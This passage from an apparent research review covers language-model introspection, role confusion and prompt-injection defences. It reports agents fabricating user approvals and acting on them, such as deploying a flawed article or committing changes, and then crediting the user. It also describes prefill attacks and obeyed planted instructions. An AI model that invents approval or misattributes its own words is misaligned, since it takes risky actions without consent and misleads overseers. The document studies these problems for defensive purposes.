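Qwen3-14B claimed 86.8% of its normal replies and 12.7% of the forced ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points and the largest among the ten models. These figures cover only the requests for which the prefill changed whether the model refused. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the forced replies (27.3% in another version of the paper). The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or even negative gaps.

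A gap of 74 points doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognizes prefills well. When the prefill makes the difference between refusing and complying, the normal reply is usually a refusal and the forced reply is harmful. A model could therefore produce a large gap by approving of refusals and disapproving of harmful text, without detecting that someone else had written part of its turn. It would then be answering the question in a third way, by judging whether an assistant ought to say the text, rather than by consulting an intention or recomputing a reply.

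A control with harmless prefills shows that this explains much of the Qwen models' behavior. Over the full set of requests, harmful prefills had given Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gaps of 22 and 42 points. When the researchers inserted innocuous text of the same length, unrelated to the request, the gaps fell to within a point of zero, so the models claimed the irrelevant text about as readily as their normal replies. A model that compared the text with a stored intention should have detected the irrelevant passages too.

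In the two larger Gemma models, by contrast, the gaps were at least as large for harmless prefills as for harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B fell in between. Gemma's answers therefore can't depend only on whether the text is harmful, although a model could also reject text that ignores the request by comparing it with the question.

#### An accident without a culprit

The researchers also asked the models, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three larger Qwen models denied tampering in almost every case, whether or not it had occurred, so their gaps were zero. This question should have been the easier one if models recognised the prefills as somebody else's work. Qwen3-14B disowned most of the forced replies but also denied that anybody had interfered with them.

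Those two answers are consistent if the model treats the reply as its own mistake. Lindsey's wording makes this easy, since the alternative to having meant the reply is "an accident". Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did somewhat better on tampering, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

The reasons models gave for disowning a reply support the same conclusion. A judge model sorted 6,767 of these reasons. About half of Llama's cited a breach of policy, and about half of Gemma's cited a failure of its safety protocols. Qwen most often just denied having intended the reply, or recast it as a hypothetical scenario. Misunderstandings, factual errors and quirks of training made up less than 8% of the reasons in every family.

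#### Removing refusal

To find out what produces these answers, Nguyen and colleagues edited six models. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal states that separates harmful from harmless requests and helps trigger refusals. The researchers altered the models' weights so that the weights could no longer add anything to the internal states along this direction, and repeated the test. In all six models, the gap shrank to within 6 points of zero.

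They also removed random directions to see whether that would close the gap too. In Gemma-3-27B it didn't. The average gap was still 17.6 points after removing a random direction, compared with 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction. But in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, removing random directions closed part of the gap. In Qwen3-14B, which had the largest gap, it closed about as much as removing the refusal direction did, so that model provides the weakest evidence that refusal specifically is responsible.

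Removing refusal also changes what counts as a correct answer. A model that no longer refuses is more likely to comply with harmful requests without a prefill, so a prefilled harmful reply is closer to what it would have written itself. If the edited model says it intended the reply, it may be describing its new dispositions accurately. The experiment shows that the models' answers depend on their tendency to refuse, but not whether they use that tendency to judge the prefilled text or to work out what they would have said.

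Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to claim their normal replies and disown the forced ones. All three training methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mostly because the models claimed more of their normal replies. The training didn't carry over to the question about tampering. In the three models that had a non-zero tampering gap before training, that gap got worse.

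The training also made most of the models easier to attack. One kind raised the success rate of harmful prefills against Gemma-3-27B by 28.6 percentage points. The researchers think this is probably because a model uses the same weights to judge its earlier words and to continue them, so training that changes how it judges them also changes what it writes next. Training a model to admit when its answers were compromised could therefore lead it to produce more compromised answers.

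### Attempts to replicate

Outside researchers can't repeat Lindsey's forced-word test on Claude because it requires access to the model's activations. Most attempts to repeat the study on open models have used its best-known test, injected thoughts. The experimenter tells the model that someone may plant a thought in its activations, adds the vector for a word to them on some trials, and asks whether the model notices anything. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the word about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Repeating this test on open models checks whether models can report on their internal states at all, so it provides indirect evidence about the forced-word result.

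In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 words on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injection at the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, again with no false alarms. But neither model named the right word in more than 14% at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong word, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apparently the models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not identify what it was.

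A general alarm of this kind doesn't easily explain Lindsey's forced-word result on its own. An unrelated concept also disturbs the model's state, but Claude accepted the forced word only when the concept matched it. The check on a forced word must therefore be sensitive to content, at least in Claude, which fits Lindsey's finding that it depends on a different layer.

One of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments also used a prefill. Before asking about injected thoughts, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the word they were going to inject, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread" for no reason. On trials with no injection, the models still never reported one, even with the odd word in their own turn. When there was an injection, the visible word helped them name the injected word much more than it helped them detect the injection. In one layer, Qwen's correct identifications rose from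 6.1% to 23.8%. The models seem to use the visible text to fill in what their internal signal leaves out, which may also be how Claude produced its stories about "bread".

#### Direct access or inference

Lederman and Mahowald's paper first appeared under the title *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* and drew a stronger conclusion. In some layers, a model reported injections far more often when asked about itself than when asked to judge a conversation with another model, although its own activations carried the injection in both cases. If the model had only inferred an injection from a general strangeness, it should have reported one in the other model just as often. The difference looked like evidence that models have direct access to their own states.

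Lederman and Mahowald now put less weight on this argument because the results depend so heavily on the prompt's wording. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, reports of injections became about as rare, so length seemed to explain the difference. When they tried a short prompt about a second model called "Chat", reports of injections into Chat became much more common. These were often still rarer than reports about the model itself, which leaves some support for direct access.

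Other results are just as sensitive to the set-up. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched Opus 4.1's 20% with Lindsey's original prompt, but that performance collapsed after small changes to the prompt. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports no successes in 400 trials on a model in which Lederman and Mahowald had found the effect. Injection strength may explain part of the disagreement, because Lederman and Mahowald needed strong injections to get reports of an injection in more than a quarter of replies.

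#### A general sense that something is wrong

*Introspection or entropy?*, another forum post, proposes a simpler explanation for the injected-thoughts results. In 14 open models, injecting a concept tended to bring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" closer together, even on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. A model that normally answers "no" when asked about an injected thought would then shift towards "yes" without detecting anything. On average, injection moved the answer about injected thoughts no further towards "yes" than it moved the answers to the factual questions.

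The same drift might make a model less sure that a forced word was an accident, but it can't explain why only the matching concept had this effect on Claude. However, the post also describes a test in which the question named one concept and the experimenter injected either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between the two. The sensitivity to content that Lindsey found in Claude may therefore be missing from these models, or it may not extend to questions about injected thoughts.

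A researcher who had run similar experiments objected in the comments that the injection in the post stayed on while the model was answering. In the commenter's own experiments, the injection stopped before the answer began, and a model could still identify the concept. Lindsey's forced-word test also avoids this problem, because the injection covered only the original sentence.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, gave open models a harder test with three kinds of trial: ordinary trials, trials with a concept injected into the model's activations, and trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. The researchers did not alter the activations in the third kind, but Llama-3.1-70B still often reported an injected thought. When it had to choose between "text manipulation", "injection" and "nothing", it performed near chance.

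G. and Lindsey used the same Llama model for their cache swaps, and their false alarms look like a similar confusion. When the researchers swapped the cache after Llama had written freely about pizza, they interfered with its stored state but didn't write any of its answer. Llama reported a prefill, one of only two verdicts the instructions allowed. A verdict of "prefilled" may therefore mean little more than that the answer and the stored state don't match.

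Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent those states *as* its own instead of merely being affected by them. Their example of something that meets only the first condition is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it exceeds a threshold. The program could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

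The forced-word test meets the first condition, because the text was identical whether or not Lindsey planted the concept. But it doesn't show that the second is met, as Lindsey acknowledges. An attention head that compares the predicted word with the actual one could produce all of Claude's answers without representing the prediction as something that Claude *intended*. Better scores on the same test wouldn't settle this, since both kinds of mechanism can give the same answers. Researchers would have to find the mechanism and check whether it only compares two words or also represents whose prediction it was.

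## Does a model mistake other people's text for its own?

In the tests so far, researchers put words under the assistant's tag and asked whether the model noticed. A model can also mistake part of a user's message or a web page for its own earlier thinking, even when every tag is correct. This is a form of *role confusion*, in which a model internally treats text as coming from a source other than the one its tag indicates.

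The mistake matters because a reasoning model is supposed to act on its own conclusions. If it mistakes someone else's text for its own reasoning, it may act on that text without checking it.

### Reading a role from the model's states

Ye and colleagues looked for role confusion with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's working state at a token, h, and gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Here the answers were five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The probe then turns the scores into probabilities:

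P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

The researchers fit the probe's weights, w and b, to examples whose role they know, without changing the model. If the probe gives a token an 85% probability of being reasoning, the model's state at that token resembles the states that reasoning tags produce.

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model, wrapping each passage in each of the five kinds of tag. The five copies had the same words, so a probe could distinguish them only by the effect of the tag. In real conversations, text under a user tag is often a question, and text under a reasoning tag usually sounds like someone thinking aloud, so a probe could score well by recognising questions and ignoring the tags. The researchers also added random filler so that a token's position didn't reveal its role, and excluded the tag tokens themselves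 from the probes' input.

### One conversation, three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues first tested gpt-oss-20b on a conversation in which a beginner asked it how to grow tomatoes. The conversation contained the user's two questions and the model's reasoning and answers. The researchers ran the same words through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside user tags.

| Tags | Reasoning that registered as reasoning | Answers that registered as assistant text |
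|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Everything tagged as user | 85% | 92% |

The second row is surprising because the probes were trained to detect only the effect of tags on the model's states. They still identified the roles when there were no tags, so text that sounds like reasoning must move the model's state in much the same direction as a reasoning tag does. In the third row, the tag and the style conflict, and the style has a much stronger effect. The probes gave reasoning tagged as user text only a 2% probability of being user text.

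But gpt-oss-20b had written this reasoning itself, so the researchers made the label wrong when they moved the text under a user tag. The model's states were more accurate than the tag in the "weights" sense of "I wrote this". The test shows that style outweighs the tag, but it included no text by someone else that the model could have mistaken for its own.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had a different model imitate gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and placed the imitations in user messages. The imitations registered as reasoning at 79% on average, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b's genuine reasoning in the same conversations. When the imitating model put the same arguments in ordinary prose, the figure fell to 29%, and the text registered mainly as the user's.

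An imitation can score higher than the original if it contains more of the habits that make reasoning recognisable. The score also started low and rose as the model read more of the imitation, just as Llama gradually adapted to unfamiliar voices in G.'s experiment.

### Four models

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison of style and tag on four open models, using 200 real conversations. They kept the users' messages, had each model write its own replies, and wrapped everything in tool tags. If the tags determined the role, all the text should have registered as tool output.

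| Model | User text, correct tag | User text, tool tag | Assistant text, correct tag | Assistant text, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

When user text was placed under tool tags, the probe still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the probability of "tool" never reached 20%. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

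The tool tags lowered every figure, but their effect was small compared with that of style. For system messages, position in the stream mattered more than the tag. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the stream registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly tagged system message that began at the hundredth token registered as system text at only 5%.

These results cover two kinds of error. One is crediting a tool's output to the user, which would happen if user text kept its role under a tool tag. The other is a model internally taking *someone else's* text for its own. The evidence for this second error comes mainly from the imitated reasoning, because the assistant text in the table was again the models' own. Ye and colleagues ran the probes on the imitated reasoning in one model, gpt-oss-20b.

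### Does the model believe it wrote the text?

Ye and colleagues may claim too much when they describe their probes as measuring what the model believes about a text's role. Putting a web article inside reasoning tags could lead the model to predict that reasoning will follow, and text that sounds like reasoning would do the same. The probe might then detect that the text is the sort that goes under a reasoning tag, which is weak evidence of who wrote it.

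A low reading for the true tag also doesn't prove that the model has lost the tag's information. A linear probe reads only the directions it learned, and other directions may hold the same information. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate instructions from data in a smaller Llama model, using prompts chosen so that individual words wouldn't give the answer away. With the ordinary architecture, the probes did this reliably after several layers. So a model may hold usable information about a text's function even if a role probe misclassifies the text because of its style.

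The model's behavior is further evidence. Ye and colleagues found that the more strongly planted text registered as a trusted role, the more often the model obeyed it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to two newer open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how strongly planted instructions registered as system text, and used AUROC to measure how well these readings distinguished the instructions from harmless text.

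The AUROC was 0.82 in one model and 0.80 in the other for instructions that the models obeyed, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those they didn't. Role confusion is therefore associated with obedience in these models too. But a measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task had a higher AUROC for the obeyed instructions, at 0.95 and 0.89.

Obeying a planted instruction doesn't prove that a model misidentified its source, because a model can apparently identify a text as suspect and follow it anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 steps where an agent had met a planted instruction and a probe had detected it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no protective action.

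The most direct test is to ask the model where the text came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) does this by adapting a memory experiment from psychology on *reality monitoring*, which means judging whether remembered content came from outside or from oneself. Six open models worked through a series of word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words and the model copied the second, and in others the model made up the second word. After 10 or 20 pairs, the model had to state where the words had come from.

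Without feedback on whether their answers were right, the models claimed about 24% of the user's words as their own. They claimed only 38% of the words they had made up, so the more common error was to credit their own words to the user. Most models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart, although Llama 3.3 70B did much better than chance. The answers were still in the context window, but the models had written both kinds of word in their own turns, so they needed to check whether the user had written the word first.

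The models did better when asked about each pair straight away. Most of their remaining errors involved words they had miscopied. A model that attributes such a word to itself is at least partly right, because the user never wrote it.

A model's answers about who wrote a text can also match the tag even when the style suggests a different author, as when DeepSeek V3 accepted Wang and colleagues' pirate insertions as its own. That result came from a different model and a different test, but it is a reason not to assume that a probe reading predicts the model's answers about authorship.

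Ye and colleagues ran their probe experiments on four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Stronger models may separate sources better, but outsiders can't run the probes on closed models.

### Search results credited to the user

One user of a search assistant running Claude 3.7 complained about a related problem. After the assistant searched the web, it insisted in later replies that the user was "showing" it the information it had found. It seemed to the user to treat the same files as if they were arriving again with every message.

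This error differs from the one in the imitation experiment because the assistant credited a tool's text to the user rather than to itself. The format is a more likely cause than style, since search results don't sound much like a person chatting. Anthropic's interface labels tool results as "user" messages, and the search product may also have attached its results to what the user typed. The complaint doesn't show which of these happened, if either did. But if the results did arrive under a user tag, the assistant correctly followed a misleading tag, and making a model pay more attention to tags would not fix that.

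### Training a model to rank its sources

The most common remedy is to train models on an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking that determines whose instruction wins in a conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool. Let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the source at rank i, and let B₀ be all possible replies. Going down the ranking, the set of acceptable replies becomes

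Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the developer requires English and the user asks for a short answer, the model can satisfy both with a short answer in English. If the user asks for French, the model can't satisfy both, so it should answer in English.

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts with reinforcement learning. Another model wrote the lower-ranked messages and kept adjusting them to target GPT-5-Mini's remaining mistakes, while a short program checked each reply. The model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary chat.

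These are large gains, but about one in eight of the human testers' attempts still succeeded. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against a persistent, adaptive attacker.

Training a model on a ranking also doesn't directly teach it who wrote what. The training rewards the model for choosing the right instruction to follow, which it could learn to do by recognising suspicious requests. Ye and colleagues think that current defences work mostly this way. They point out that a model that can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation can only guard against imitations by becoming warier of everything that sounds like reasoning, including its own. The ranking that Guo and colleagues use leaves out the model's own earlier words.

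In many open models, the tag has less authority than the ranking implies. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 of them conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction was presented. In one comparison, the operator's policy came first, either in a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message with a line of plain text naming the operator as its source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or choosing where to save a file, the models followed the policy over the conflicting instruction less often when it was in the real system message. The difference was between 6 and 49 percentage points, and every model showed it, with and without extended reasoning.

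Order also mattered a great deal. The models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Laddha and colleagues measured whom the models obeyed, not whom they took to be the author. Still, a ranking by role can't be reliable if moving a line changes which one the models obey.

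### Marking the source of every token

Developers could mark each token with its source, rather than marking only where a message starts and ends. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that such a marker is secure only if users can't write it and no layer can change it. A marker made of ordinary tokens fails the first condition because anyone can type it.

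One method, instructional segment embedding (ISE), works on the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the first layer. As *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) explains, the software gives each token a number for its source, such as system, user, data or output, and the model adds a learned list of numbers for that source to the token's embedding:

xᵢ = e(tokenᵢ) + s(sourceᵢ)

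The word "delete" then enters the model in a slightly different form depending on where it came from. An outsider can imitate the developer's style but can't change the number the software assigns.

However, the marker can help only if later layers preserve it. When Zverev and colleagues tested ISE with two sources, instructions and data, linear probes could separate the two perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the probes could separate them only about as well as in an ordinary model. ISE also didn't consistently make models better at ignoring instructions inside data.

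### Keeping instructions and data apart

Zverev and colleagues' own method, ASIDE, makes a larger change to the embedding. It leaves instruction tokens as they are and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The numbers in the embedding form pairs, and each pair changes as follows:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotated embedding has the same length as the original but is at right angles to it. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, and the model adapts to the rotated embeddings during fine-tuning. In this design, probes could separate instructions from data perfectly from the first layer, and in later layers the separation stayed stronger than in the other designs.

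One test measures whether models follow real instructions but not instructions that are part of the data. ASIDE models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher on it than ordinary models trained on the same data. ASIDE also reduced how often models obeyed planted instructions, from an average of 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When Zverev and colleagues gave planted text the unrotated embedding, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so much of the protection came from the rotation itself.

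*Semantic Overlays* (2026) calculates that ASIDE closed 48% of the gap between its starting point and perfect separation. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. More importantly for authorship, ASIDE has only two categories, so a user's request and an operator's policy may both count as instructions, and the model's earlier replies have no category of their own.

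Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, do include one. They label every token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user or another trusted source, or an untrusted source. Besides adding a marker to the embedding, they change how strongly tokens can draw on one another. In each attention layer, the score for a query and a key gets an extra term that depends only on the two tokens' sources:

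score = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(sourceᵢ, sourceⱼ)

B starts out strongly negative when the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted text, and zero for every other pair. With an illustrative value of −5, an untrusted token would get less than 1% of the weight it would otherwise have, before the layer rescales the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks unlike the training data, the models obeyed planted instructions at most 0.05% of the time, compared with up to 18% for ordinary models with the same fine-tuning. When the researchers set B to zero but kept the embedding marker, the models obeyed between 12% and 98% of the time. As with ISE, marking the tokens wasn't enough without something that forced the model to use the mark.

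The drawback is that when the application labels a source such as a web page as untrusted, the model largely ignores the useful facts in it along with any planted instructions. An agent that mainly reads web pages would need finer labels, and somebody would have to decide which parts of a page to trust.

The design's label for the model's own words also helps self-recognition less than one might expect. At the start of training, B treats the model's words and the user's identically, and the extra training objectives push apart only the operator's and the user's markers. Zhang and colleagues tested obedience and general usefulness, but not whether the model could tell its own words from the user's. The application assigns the label, so if it accepts a forged assistant turn in the record, the model will receive the forged words marked as its own.

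## Does a model mistake its own text for the user's?

A model can also mistake its own words for the user's. This is worrying in an agent because people rely on agents to ask before doing anything risky. If an agent answers its own question and attributes the answer to the user, it could take a risky action without the user's approval.

### "That was your message"

In January 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed an instruction it had written itself and published an article full of typos. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking it to preview a draft and list the five worst errors. Claude listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and put the draft online. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and went on to fix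 the errors.

In a second case, Claude had found only some of the flight prices that Dwyer wanted. It asked whether to run the search again, then answered for the user, "That's enough, thanks!" In the invented reply, it also praised one of the fares and said the user would look up the missing routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar cases from other people. One user's agent told itself to "tear down" a rented machine with an expensive AI chip, then claimed that the user had given the order. Another agent asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and took its own reply as approval.

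Hallucinated user messages also appeared when no user was present. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a forum post from April 2026, describes agents that were monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, Claude wrote itself a message headed "Human:" and acted on it, sometimes by changing how it monitored the training. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

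A commenter on the post saw Claude ask whether to commit some changes. A notice then appeared that a background task had finished, followed by a message that agreed to the commit and chose a new default setting. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed that message. Claude agreed that it wasn't the user's and dropped the plan, but didn't say that it had written the message itself.

These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs. Most of them involve the agent giving itself permission, but Dwyer points out that people may notice only the cases where the permission leads to something bad. Another commenter on the forum post worried that a model could invent a user who lets it skip a test, and so cheat without disobeying anyone. None of the reports shows that Claude had such a motive. Still, no person gave the approvals, which matters for who should be held responsible for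 the results.

### Software or model?

Dwyer initially blamed the *harness*, the software that surrounds the model, runs its tools and assembles each request. In this explanation, the harness labels some of the model's internal text as the user's, and the model misattributes the text only because of the false label. The other explanation is that the model writes the user's side of the conversation, as a base model would when continuing a transcript, and later treats what it wrote as a real message from the user.

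A reader can't distinguish these cases from a screenshot, but could from a raw log that recorded exactly what the model generated and what the harness sent back to it.

| What went wrong | The model's raw output | The next request to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The harness relabelled the model's words | Contains the words | Has the words in a user message |
| The harness added words of its own | Doesn't contain the words | Has the words in a user message |
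| The model wrote the user's part and believed it | Contains the words | Has the words in an assistant message |

The log should also keep the special markers that separate turns. Harnesses normally stop the model when it generates the marker that ends its turn. If the model went on to generate a real user tag, the harness should have stopped it sooner, but if it only wrote "Human:" as ordinary text, it may not have generated an end-of-turn marker at all.

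Dwyer blamed the harness because Claude seemed so sure the user had sent the message. This is weak evidence, because the role probes in open models showed that style can outweigh a correct tag, and "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write. Dwyer later added that other people also doubted the explanation because they had seen similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT, often when a conversation had nearly filled the context window.

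A false label also can't explain why the sentences existed. Dwyer hadn't typed them, so Claude almost certainly generated them. They sound like a customer talking to an assistant, and relabelling a piece of Claude's reasoning wouldn't make it sound that way.

Claude has one legitimate reason to write in a user's voice, which is to instruct a *subagent*, another instance of the model that handles part of a job. Dwyer suspected that subagents were involved, and a harness might conceivably deliver such instructions to the wrong place. But this message thanked its recipient for its work and promised to check the remaining flights by hand, and instructions to a subagent are unlikely to do either.

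The commenter's excerpt also suggests that the model wrote the invented approval. Claude Code puts a particular symbol in front of whatever a person types, and the approval doesn't have it. So Claude Code did not display the approval as typed input, although the underlying request may have been different.

#### Writing the user's lines

Chat models can write plausible user messages, though not reliably. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) gave 11 open models a question, let each one answer, then added the tag that opens a user turn and had the same model continue. Another model judged whether the continuation was a genuine reaction to the answer.

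On school maths problems, most of the models almost never reacted like a user when they always chose the most likely token. They often repeated the original question or kept talking as the assistant. With random sampling at the standard temperature, Qwen3.5-27B produced a genuine reaction 22% of the time on the maths problems and 36% on expert-level science questions. gpt-oss-120b still did so only 0.1% of the time on the maths problems.

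Shekkizhar and colleagues also cut some of the assistant's answers short and ended others with a general question, such as "What do you think?" Both changes made genuine reactions more common in models that were sensitive to what the assistant had said. After one such question, GLM-4.7, writing as the user, praised its own poem and complained that it was shorter than requested.

In the flight search and in both cases about committing changes, Claude had just asked a question, so an unanswered question may be one trigger for an invented reply. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers opened the user's turn for the models, whereas Claude apparently wrote the user's words during its own turn.

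Developers might also strengthen this ability by accident. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns. The training targeted only the assistant's replies, but the model also became better at writing the user's replies.

#### Both faults in one session

The two explanations can also both be true. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported seeing messages they had never sent. According to *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had offered several options. A message then appeared with the heading "Human:", the date and time, and the words "I choose B" in Chinese, and the agent went ahead as though the user had chosen.

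Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The editor sometimes sent the model a notice that its reply had been interrupted and should continue, even when the reply was complete. The model sometimes repeated the labels that the editor puts around a user's message, so its output looked like a real user message. Together the faults produced a loop that used up the customer's quota. Staff later said the false interruptions had become much rarer, but they were still tracking the invented user messages.

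#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic found at least one labelling fault in Claude Code, which had treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Such a message could approve an action that was waiting for permission. Anthropic's release notes from June 2026 describe a fix.

A change in July is more closely related to the reported cases. The notice a model receives when a background task finishes now includes a statement that no human input has occurred. Anthropic says the change is meant to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on".

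This remedy suggests that the model was at least part of the problem. If the harness had only mislabeled a message, correcting the label would have been enough. Anthropic instead added a statement for the model to read, which makes sense if notices had been arriving where the user's answer would normally appear. The invented approval that the commenter reported followed such a notice.

Claude's message format may have made the confusion more likely. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 became the first Claude model to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different companies' models. Before that, a harness had no separate role for events that came from neither the user nor the model.

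The reports continued with the new model. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent observer, lists a bug report in which Opus 4.8 invented tool outputs and a user instruction. This happened after part of a batch of tool calls was cancelled, or when the batch appeared empty. Here too, the model may have filled in a message that would normally have come next but was missing.

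Without raw logs, outsiders can't say how many of these cases began in the harness. Even the harness's developer can struggle to trace a fault. Anthropic reports that it had trouble reproducing a different bug in Claude Code, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, because two unrelated experiments were running at the same time.

### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source monitoring* is the ability to judge where a memory came from, such as which friend told a story. People use one part of it, reality monitoring, to judge whether they locked the front door or only thought about locking it.

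The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people infer a memory's origin from its characteristics. As Ranjan and colleagues summarise the theory, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and surrounding context, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. For example, remembering the cold key and the click of the lock suggests that the door is locked, but remembering only the decision to lock it doesn't.

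This inference can fail in a predictable way. In experiments with word pairs, people tend to believe that someone showed them a word when they had thought of it themselves. A word that comes to mind without effort leaves few traces of thinking, so it can later seem to have come from outside. The error is more common when people study many related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", which all bring "sleep" to mind.

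A language model has an advantage over a person in telling who wrote what, because the conversation is in its context window and it doesn't have to rely on memory.

### Six models and a list of word pairs

Ranjan and colleagues had models copy or complete word pairs from an experiment with human participants. For each pair, the model also rated how closely the two words were related, labeled the second word "internal" (its own) or "external" (the user's), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

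The six models were four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. In the first experiment, each model answered the question about a word's source during the same trial. Sometimes it completed all the steps in a single reply, and sometimes the researchers spread them over four turns.

All six models identified their own words correctly every time, but a model that labeled every word as its own would do the same. When the steps were spread over turns, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9% of the words the user had supplied, so its balanced accuracy was about 74%.

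The reason for Gemma's errors changed with the format. When it copied and attributed the words in one reply, it miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words but correctly attributed every word it had copied properly. With separate turns, it miscopied 10.4% but attributed only 53.5% of the properly copied words to the user. Putting a turn between copying a word and answering a question about it seems to have been enough to make this model misattribute the word.

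#### After a delay

In the second experiment, which used delayed questions, Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations per model at each length (10 or 20 pairs), with and without feedback on the answers. This table shows the results averaged over all six models.

| | User's words called external | Model's own words called internal | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
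| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models labeled 61.5% of their own words external. They also labeled most of the user's words external, so they gave this answer in about 68.9% of all cases. Random guessing at that rate would be right on 68.9% of the user's words and 31.1% of the models' own. The models did only about 7.4 percentage points better on each.

The gap between 76.3% and 38.5% therefore shows that models prefer the answer "external", not that they keep better track of what the user wrote. Ranjan and colleagues connect the gap to Johnson and Raye's theory, in which outside information leaves a more distinctive memory, but a preference for one answer produces the same numbers. The researchers varied the order of the two options, so the models weren't simply choosing whichever came first.

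One version of Gemma 3 27B shows how strong the preference can be. In 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, it called all of its own words external, and in the other 24 it called them all internal. It seems to have chosen one answer for its own words in each conversation instead of judging each word separately.

Models also differed widely around the 57.4% average. Ranjan and colleagues measured how well each model separated the two sources after correcting for its bias toward one answer. They used d′, which is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, like the X in Davidson and colleagues' formula. Without feedback, most models scored about zero.

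Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. If the model had no bias toward either answer, those scores would correspond to about 84% and 79% correct. This one model may therefore account for most of the six-model average's small advantage over guessing.

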